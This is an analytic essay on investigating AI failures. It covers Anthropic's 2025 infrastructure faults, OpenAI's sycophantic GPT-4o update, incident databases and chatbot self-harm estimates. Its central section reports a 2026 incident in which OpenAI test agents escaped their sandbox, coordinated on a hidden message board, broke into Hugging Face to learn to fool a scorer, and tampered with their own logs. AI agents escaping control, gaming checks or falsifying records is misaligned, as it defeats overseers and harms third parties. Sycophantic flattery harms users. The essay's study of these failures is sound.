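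Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the best case for taking explanations seriously. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make judgments such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted the first model's answer about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

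gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, for example, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that they contain some information about the model that other models lack. But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations misled all five of the predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence as mixed on whether models have privileged access to their own states.

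A self-critical explanation is no more reliable than any other. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers told six leading models the correct answer after each test and asked them to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical, and 68 of the 114 contained some form of the word "stereotype". Its judgments were also the most strongly affected by the bias it described.

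An investigator can still use an explanation as a lead. If the explanation is that an instruction was ambiguous, the investigator can reword the instruction and run both versions a few hundred times.

### Anthropic's three faults

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

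The first began on August 5, when about 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29 engineers made a routine change to how they distributed traffic between servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to those servers. The share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

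The 0.8 and 30 percent figures are compatible because the first is a share of requests and the second is a share of people. Even at a constant 0.8 percent, a person who sent 45 requests would have about a 30 percent chance of having at least one misrouted, if each request was independent. In practice, follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

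The second fault, introduced on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, which could exclude the most probable next word from consideration. A patch from December 2024 had hidden this bug until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug's effects changed with unrelated operations and with whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in one model, Haiku 3.5, and suspected it in Sonnet 4 but could not reproduce it there. The post-mortem does not give the share of requests affected by the second or third fault.

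Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests. A rough calculation shows how a test could miss the first fault. Suppose a model normally gets 80 percent of 1,000 questions right, and every misdirected request produces a wrong answer. A fault affecting 0.8 percent of requests would lower the score by about 0.6 points, but chance alone often moves the score by more than one point. A fault affecting 16 percent would lower it by almost 13 points, but only if the test ran on the affected servers. Anthropic promised to start running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, which suggests that it had not been doing so.

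The user reports were also hard to interpret, because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. They still led to the investigation. Reports from people matter for other systems too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

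An outsider can check some of Anthropic's claims but not the most important numbers:

| Claim | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Some answers contained stray characters | Conversations that users saved at the time |
| The company was fixing the faults in September | Its time-stamped public notices |
| The compiler had a bug | The test case Anthropic shared with the compiler's engineers, who could confirm or deny it |
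| The first fault affected 0.8 to 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests | Nothing public, since this requires the company's logs |
| Anthropic never lowers quality because of demand | Nothing public, and even the logs might not settle it |

The documents contain two small discrepancies. In a September 12 notice in *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic reported that it saw no ongoing issues. But according to the post-mortem, less than 0.0004 percent of requests through Google Cloud were still being misrouted as late as September 16. The post-mortem also gives both August 25 and August 26 as the date of the code change behind the third fault.

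Anthropic's admission that up to 16 percent of requests went wrong is fairly strong evidence. Its statement that it never reduces quality to save capacity is much weaker evidence, because it would probably say so even if it did.

### OpenAI's over-agreeable update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday, April 27, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An investigator therefore could not tell from the date alone which version produced a conversation saved that Monday.

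OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The developer Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) welcomed the longer account that OpenAI published on May 2.

The second account describes the training in more detail. OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

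According to the longer account, some expert testers also had doubts before the launch, saying that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's tests on prepared questions generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version so that the company could compare the results. None of the pre-launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI put the favourable results ahead of the testers' unease and launched the update, which it later described as the wrong call.

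The A/B test was poor evidence on this point. OpenAI's A/B tests measure ratings, preferences and usage, and a flattering model could do well on all three whether or not it was better in other ways. The likelihood ratio of a good result was therefore probably close to 1. The thumbs-up ratings had also helped to train the model, so high ratings in the test partly showed that the training had worked as designed. An average can also be high if a model pleases most users slightly and encourages a few to do something dangerous.

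The conclusion that OpenAI should have listened to its testers may partly reflect hindsight bias. The post-mortem does not report how many testers were uneasy, or how often testers had felt the same about updates that caused no trouble. Some testers were worried about tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing.

Users could see the flattery and save examples for only a few days. After OpenAI withdrew the update, nobody outside the company could test it. OpenAI is the only source for the test results, the testers' comments and the role of the new reward signal. Its admission that it overrode its own testers is embarrassing, which makes it more credible than the explanation of the cause. OpenAI wrote only that the changes "may have played a part". It could test this by training the same update without the thumbs-up signal and comparing the two models,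 but the post-mortem reports no such experiment.

Ezell and colleagues use this incident as an example of a system factor. That classification fits the training but leaves out the decision to launch. Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators also need an organisation's internal records, such as those describing its safeguards and how it approves decisions or escalates concerns. In this case the most valuable record would be whatever the testers wrote before the launch.

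## Comparing rival accounts of one AI incident

Outsiders saw far more of OpenAI's records after an incident in the summer of 2026 than they had after its over-agreeable update. AI agents in an internal test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment, organised themselves on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product that had reduced safeguards during the test. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI's products behave in ordinary use.

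The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about its test, and on July 20 the two companies compared their findings. Login credentials that OpenAI had found among its agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. This is strong evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible, because the two companies kept separate records and OpenAI had good reason to hope for a different answer.

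### Four accounts of the breach

Hugging Face published a post-mortem on July 29, and OpenAI published one on August 26. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that study AI risks, released a third account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Journalists then compared the reports, and the table draws on two of their articles, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) and a September article by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

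| Account | Access | Interest | Scope | What only this account provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own systems | A victim with weaknesses of its own to explain, and OpenAI as a customer | The intrusion into its systems | Code and other evidence from the attacked systems |
| OpenAI | All its own records and staff | The operator of the agents, with lawsuits and new laws to fear | May to late July | Early warnings inside the company, and what staff did about them |
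| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine OpenAI researchers | Wants companies to invite outside investigators again | The agents' behaviour from June 26 to July 13 | The agents' reasoning and probable motive |
| Press (Forlini, Mission Local) | Published reports, interviews and hearings | Needs a clear story quickly | Whatever readers would find newsworthy | What the other accounts omit, and how officials responded |

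The most damaging facts about OpenAI come from the company itself. Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting online without permission. On June 27 an alert led staff to an earlier run of the same hacking test, in which agents were also using a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the agents' activity caused an outage on July 4, the company investigated, made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The agents got online again the next day.

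OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight bias is a danger here because the report does not mention how many similar alerts came to nothing. But the staff who responded on June 27 had already found the message board, and they didn't need to know about Hugging Face to see that the agents were evading their restrictions. OpenAI also wrote that in early July the board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents. This could be true even though staff had found the board, if nobody told the leaders. The messages staff sent each other between June 27 and July 7 could show whether anyone did, but no outsider has published an examination of them.

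Some of the wording in OpenAI's report presents the company favorably. In one heading, OpenAI calls the test environment "secure", although the report later explains how the agents left it. Forlini noticed that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents and that its report contained less technical evidence than Hugging Face's. The investigators described the instructions in their own report. They wrote that the instructions clearly told agents to attack the target only through one specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail the test.

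OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel", so legal privilege may cover that work.

### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The first transcripts they received, about 285, came from a search for signs of the intrusion. That search selected on the outcome, so it would tend to miss agents that had used the message board but left Hugging Face alone. The investigators pointed out the gap, and for the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, from a search for any agent that had used the main board. To check the new set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in it for the agents that wrote them. They estimated that the set covered the agents behind well over 95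 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in. But that figure covers only agents that had found the others. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 took part in the board at all. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the roughly 700 attackers were at most 3.5 percent of all the agents launched. A reader who has only one of these percentages could easily think the behaviour was either universal or rare.

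OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the terms. The investigators wrote that the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they marked. Their private report to the company had contained more than a hundred verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them thirty in the published report, so they paraphrased others.

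The two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI requested the last one, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question is fair, but its answer could shift some of the blame away from OpenAI. The answer was largely yes. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs could not be broken into by the permitted route, and agents with impossible tasks looked widely for ways to cheat. In support of this, Forlini reports OpenAI's figure that about 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22 percent. That would make a task in this group about 47 times as likely to come up as one outside it.

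Nobody could rerun the incident because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main research model. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either.

The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free computing credits and estimated that they used about $400,000 worth. They could not have done the work without these credits. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, tokens being the short pieces of text that a model processes. Even if each transcript had been only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, three people reading eight hours a day would have needed more than seven years to read them all.

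Wijk and colleagues gave most of the transcript reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These AI analysts missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One failed to make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the analysts had produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but wrote that they might have missed it if it had.

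The transcripts were also not entirely reliable, because agents had put false entries into about 7 percent of them, apparently as small experiments. The investigators found the false entries easy to recognise. Automatic logs are usually the most trustworthy evidence, but not if the system under investigation can alter them.

In a footnote, the investigators admitted that they had worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that this worry "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. Any distortion therefore probably favours OpenAI, so the criticisms that remain deserve extra weight, and the absence of criticism is only weak evidence that there was nothing to criticise.

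### Why the agents attacked

Early press reports commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool an automated scorer that they expected to check how they had obtained their answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers themselves within hours of setting up the board on July 8, about two days before the attack began. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not used such a check.

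The order of events is good evidence against the first explanation. If the agents had attacked to get the answers, they should not have had them already, so that explanation fails a hoop test. The messages on the board establish the order without relying on the agents' stated reasoning. The claim about the scorer is less certain because it depends more on that reasoning, which can omit what influenced a model, and on the AI analysts' summaries. The investigators wrote only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" in this way.

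OpenAI's report is closer to the press version. The company says agents inferred that Hugging Face might have models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. The two accounts don't directly contradict each other, since hundreds of agents may well have been looking for different things. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not discuss the difference.

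The simpler account persisted after it was corrected. In September, Mission Local cited the investigators' report but still wrote that the agents had essentially been trying to steal the answers. The distinction matters for prevention because the agents already had the answers. Hiding the answers better would not have stopped the agents, but removing the impossible tasks might have.

### What nobody outside checked

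The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the company's own investigation and repairs. As a result, the independent report supports some of OpenAI's claims and leaves others where they were:

| OpenAI's claim | What Wijk and colleagues could add |
|---|---|
| Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Confirmation from the agents' transcripts and messages |
| Agents first gained administrator access to an internal server on June 26 | One transcript from that time, but no check that it was the first |
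| In early July the responsible leaders did not know about the message board | Nothing |
| Attacks on OpenAI's own systems did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach | Nothing |
| The incident did not affect customer data | Nothing |
| The safeguards on its released products would have detected the attack | An opinion that one type of safeguard would probably have blocked many of the actions, but no test |

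The two reports also leave open whether the agents' messages from late June still exist. OpenAI wrote that on July 5 it took the compromised server offline and "preserved its storage". It told the investigators that switching to a fresh server the next day had erased the messages on the earlier board. Both statements can be true if the new server started empty and OpenAI kept a copy of the old one, which may still contain the messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, so anyone with the power to demand records should ask for that copy.

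### Who can demand the evidence

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood but could have decided not to. Whether outsiders get evidence without an invitation depends on the law, particularly on how it defines an incident.

OpenAI did notify the authorities in the European Union. But EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons by developers with the rest of the industry, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. A company can therefore comply without the public learning why an incident happened.

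California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said at a hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He gave no reason in the quoted remarks, but descriptions of the law suggest two. The duty covers a short list of incidents that happen outside an evaluation, such as injury, death or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, and this breach began in an evaluation. It also injured nobody. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reports that legislators had narrowed the duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm. They had also dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030, according to a California State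 Assembly committee analysis.

The exemption for evaluations makes sense for tests that stay inside the laboratory, where developers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, but less so once the agents are on another company's servers. Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so the public had little evidence it could use to question his judgment.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits, but we can only guess whether an audit would have caught this problem. Wiener was also running for Congress when he made the claim.

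A federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has the same gap as SB 53. Two members of Congress introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach. The bill would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The bill would apparently not have applied to this breach.

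GovAI wants reporting duties to cover near misses and events during training, evaluation or internal use. It also recommends mandatory independent investigations of the most serious events, rules about which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Better tracing might have helped in July, when OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to connect the breach with its own test. To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI suggests trying some legal protection for companies that make them.

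In October three US agencies published guidance that comes closer to what GovAI wants. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that it covers training and evaluation and defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, so the Hugging Face breach would almost certainly qualify, and the message board probably would have qualified before the breach. The guidance asks companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with and write incident reports, but compliance is voluntary.

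Two other proposals would each create a permanent investigative board. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to examine AI-driven attacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI. On November 18, a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act to set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that a majority of the board would have to vote for each investigation. The board could not regulate companies, enforce rules or assign legal liability. The bill includes rules on access to information, but neither this article nor ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*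 mentions a power to make companies hand over records. Without that power, the board would depend on invitations, much as METR did.

### Voluntary access or compulsory investigation

The Hugging Face investigation shows the benefits of voluntary access. Wijk and colleagues arrived eight days after OpenAI's public admission, while the company was still working out what had happened. OpenAI invited them back twice, gave them the agents' unedited reasoning, and raised their computing limit tenfold when the amount of data became a problem. An official drafting a legal demand in July might not have known to ask for a message board. Compulsion could also make companies more guarded. Hoefer points out that a candid report on what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies already respond to that risk by letting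 lawyers control what investigators write down.

The first argument for compulsory investigation is that OpenAI kept some subjects out of the investigation's scope. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the investigators did a good job but hardly discussed the company's organisational failures. Members of Congress had asked OpenAI for key records with little success. Voluntary investigations also cover a biased sample of incidents, because a company that expects to look negligent has less reason to invite investigators. Investigators with legal powers do not have to worry about whether a company will invite them next time.

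Voluntary access worked well for learning how the agents behaved but produced almost nothing about how the company made its decisions. Compulsory powers therefore seem most useful for getting evidence about those decisions. Companies can still cooperate under such powers, as when an airline's engineers help with an air-crash investigation that the airline cannot decline. A duty to preserve records is probably the most urgent part, because the records must survive until legislators decide who should read them, which could take years.

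In early December 2026 the federal bills were still proposals, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January will lapse. The state rules may change too. As introduced, another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers, although one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the breach.

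Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Johnson (2026) reported on December 2, in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. Markey has promised many subpoenas, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A congressional committee could subpoena the internal messages that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine. But the committee would have its own interest in the findings, since its members campaign on the results and choose which documents to release.

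## Counting AI failures

The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 AI agents and prompted several investigations. In an incident database, a collection of failure reports arranged for search and counting, it would probably be a single entry. A 2025 incident in which Apple's AI announced the winner of a darts championship before the final had been played is also a single entry. Drawing conclusions from the number of entries requires knowing how incidents come to be included.

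### What the databases collect

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people to send in reports, mostly news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors apparently send in articles they happen to read. Human editors then decide whether each report describes a new incident or one already in the database. The data used in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) contained 3,805 reports describing 815 incidents.

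The AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the database does not independently judge every factual claim, so an entry may describe an accusation that a court later rejects.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a largely automatic AI incident monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and later articles are likely to create a second entry. A death is therefore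 likely to be counted again if news of a lawsuit over it appears months later. The monitor's method also changed in November 2024, and until the OECD finishes reclassifying older entries, an increase across that date may come partly from the new software.

The third database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy), records public controversies as well as harm, whether they involve AI or ordinary algorithms.

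| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the events | Contributors, checked by editors | A news service, sorted by language models | Editors using public sources |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Harm, or plausible future harm | Harm or public controversy |
| Size in mid-2026 | About 1,500 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | 2,249 records |

It is hard to tell from incident counts how often AI fails. The OECD monitor lists about six times as many incidents as the AIID, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that, as of July 2025, there was no agreed definition of an AI incident.

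The databases also overlap less than one might expect. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, compared 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AIID incidents with the word "agent" in their titles, and found only six in both. The two-list method for estimating unreported failures would put the total at about 53. This figure is rough because both databases depend on the news, and the same incident may be listed as a "bot" failure in one and an "agent" failure in the other.

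### What a rising count can mean

The number of recorded failures depends on three things:

recorded failures = number of uses × failures per use × share of failures recorded

If the number of reported AI failures triples, people may be using AI three times as much, AI may have become three times as dangerous, or reporters may have become more interested in it. The count alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

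Mengesha and colleagues divide the last factor into six steps. Somebody has to detect the harm and recognise that AI played a part in it. A record has to survive and reach someone willing to report it. Then the database has to pick up the report and accept it under its definition. If 70 percent of the remaining failures get through each step, about 12 percent of all failures will reach the database. If people become more willing to report failures, so that 90 percent get through that step, the count will rise by 29 percent even if the number of failures stays the same.

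Some failures are much more likely than others to be recorded. A shocking answer from an American chatbot can become news within hours. A credit-scoring program that penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never appear in any database, even if it harms far more people.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* interprets its data cautiously. It sorts media reports into 14 themes and describes whether each theme's share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining. A theme's share can decline even as its incidents become more common, if coverage of other themes grows faster.

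### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate amount of use from harm per use for one kind of failure. They asked how often people in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. No public source gives these numbers for all chatbots, so they estimated them in five steps:

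1. Start with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, who increased from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025.
2. Keep the 18 percent who are in the United States.
3. Divide by ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic, which fell from about 75 to 60 percent, to include its rivals. This gives 34 million American users a week at the start and 243 million at the end.
4. Multiply by 0.15 percent, the share of weekly users whose conversations, according to OpenAI, contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
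5. Multiply by the share of poor responses, which they took from OpenAI's tests as about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

For a week in January 2024, this gives about 51,000 conversations at risk and 31,000 with poor responses. The yearly totals are:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations at risk | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with poor responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
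| Poor responses per conversation at risk | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The number of poor responses rose by about two thirds, but the rate fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while harm per use declines. The number of people harmed may still be rising.

The yearly totals also hide a sharp fall during 2025. On the same assumptions, there were roughly 150,000 poor responses a week in July 2025 but about 29,000 in December, slightly fewer than in January 2024. Comparing the two years makes the problem appear to be growing, even though the estimated weekly number fell by about 80 percent between July and December. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a single period.

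### One company's figures

The result depends heavily on a post that OpenAI published in October 2025, and nobody outside the company has publicly audited its figures. Doubling the 0.15 percent in both years would double both the number of conversations and the number of poor responses, so the rates would still be 0.60 and 0.33. The fall in the rate comes entirely from the fifth step, the share of poor responses.

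OpenAI measured that share on conversations it described as challenging, so the share in ordinary conversations was probably below 60 percent. The company gave no figures for models older than GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024, so the estimate for the first months of that year is a guess.

Mengesha and colleagues then applied OpenAI's percentages to every other chatbot. Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot. The percentages for Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and are popular with teenagers, may be quite different, because such chatbots tend to agree with their users. If OpenAI's rivals had not improved at all during 2025, the overall rate that year would have been about 0.43 instead of 0.33.

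OpenAI also had an interest in these figures, since it was already facing a lawsuit over a user's suicide. The 0.15 percent figure is fairly credible because it implies that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, which a company is unlikely to invent. The claim that its newer models respond much better is weaker evidence, because OpenAI would want to report this and it chose the test.

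To express their uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate might be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They drew many random values from those ranges and classified the results:

| Classification | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Mitigating | 58.6% |
| Unclassifiable | 31.6% |
| Escalating (exposure and harm per use both growing) | 9.8% |

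These percentages look more precise than they are, because the factors of 2 and 1.5 are rough judgments. The draws for harm and exposure are independent, but Mengesha and colleagues calculated the harm from the exposure. An error in the number of users would change both and barely change the rate, so the table overstates the uncertainty in this respect. But it does not account for errors that favour one side, such as a company grading its newer models too generously.

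The same method could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Attackers don't announce how often they try, and failed attacks usually go unreported.

### When one news story counts as thousands of cases

Mengesha and colleagues also searched the databases for cases that matched their question. A language model found two matches in the AIID for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated that the 2025 matches involved between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations.

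Only six of those 12 matches were about individual people. Of the other six, three were about safety tests and three were composite stories, which describe a general pattern instead of one event. Two of the composite stories accounted for almost all of the increase. One was about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was about chatbot characters apparently designed to promote self-harm and other dangers.

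The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed composite stories and duplicates, one case remained from 2024 and three from 2025.

The paper describes the databases as pointing in the same direction as its main estimate. This is weak support for the estimate, because one of the stories that inflated the AIID figure was about OpenAI's numbers, so counting it as confirmation uses the same source twice. The inflated figure also shows that a company can add thousands of cases to a database by publishing its failures, while a company that doesn't publish them adds none.

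### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. The conversations covered about seven months and filled more than 3,000 printed pages. In August, his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

According to the complaint, he first used the chatbot for schoolwork and gradually began to confide in it, and it discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, according to the complaint.

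The rate of poor responses could not reveal this pattern because it counts each conversation separately. A chatbot might respond acceptably most of the time even when the whole history showed that somebody needed to step in. The rate also doesn't show whether the company already had a warning. After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which Mengesha and colleagues list as one difficulty in interpreting the company's figures.

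The parents' lawyers chose the excerpts in the complaint. In its November 2025 reply, OpenAI argued that the excerpts were selective and needed more context, and denied that ChatGPT had caused their son's death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not compare either side's selection with the whole record.

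Both sides' numbers can be correct. The count of a hundred suggestions to seek help leaves out what the chatbot wrote on the other pages, and the count of 377 flagged messages leaves out how it answered them. If the full transcripts support the complaint, they show that a company's software can detect months of worsening messages without anyone intervening, but not how often this happens. The estimate of 4 million poor responses doesn't show how many of those conversations contributed to anyone's injury or death.

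### Robotaxi crashes

Crashes of driverless taxis are easier to count, because the US road safety agency NHTSA has required companies to report them since 2021. Mengesha and colleagues give vehicle crash filings as an example of direct measurement from an authoritative source, the strongest kind of evidence in their scheme. Companies may also publish how many miles their cars have driven. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, announced that it had passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. The first 100 million miles took years, and the next 100 million took about seven months. Waymo could therefore have had as many crashes in those seven months as in all the years before without its cars becoming any more dangerous.

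Crash reports contain a short narrative and standard fields, such as the car's speed and any injuries. A company can ask NHTSA to withhold the narrative as confidential business information. In the data NHTSA released in 2025, the public could read Waymo's narratives but not those of Tesla, which started a robotaxi service in Austin that June. A company can change what it claims as confidential, so anyone comparing the two should start with NHTSA's latest data.

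Without the narratives, it is hard to tell whether a car hit someone or another driver hit it. Suppose there are two hypothetical companies. The first has 40 crashes in 20 million miles, and its narratives show that its own car contributed to 10 of them, or 0.5 per million miles. The second has 8 crashes in 2 million miles and withholds the narratives. Its rate could be anywhere from 0 to 4 per million miles, so nobody can tell which company's cars drive better. The standard fields would narrow that range somewhat, since they may show that a car was stopped when the crash happened.

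A published narrative is still the company's own account and may omit important facts. Cruise's report to NHTSA on its 2023 crash left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. Crash rates are also harder to compare when staff ride in the cars. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin carried an employee to monitor safety in 2025, so their crash rate partly measured how well those employees supervised them.

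### Two taxonomies from 2026

Researchers also use collections of incidents to build taxonomies of failure types. They usually report each type's share of the collection, which readers can easily mistake for a failure rate.

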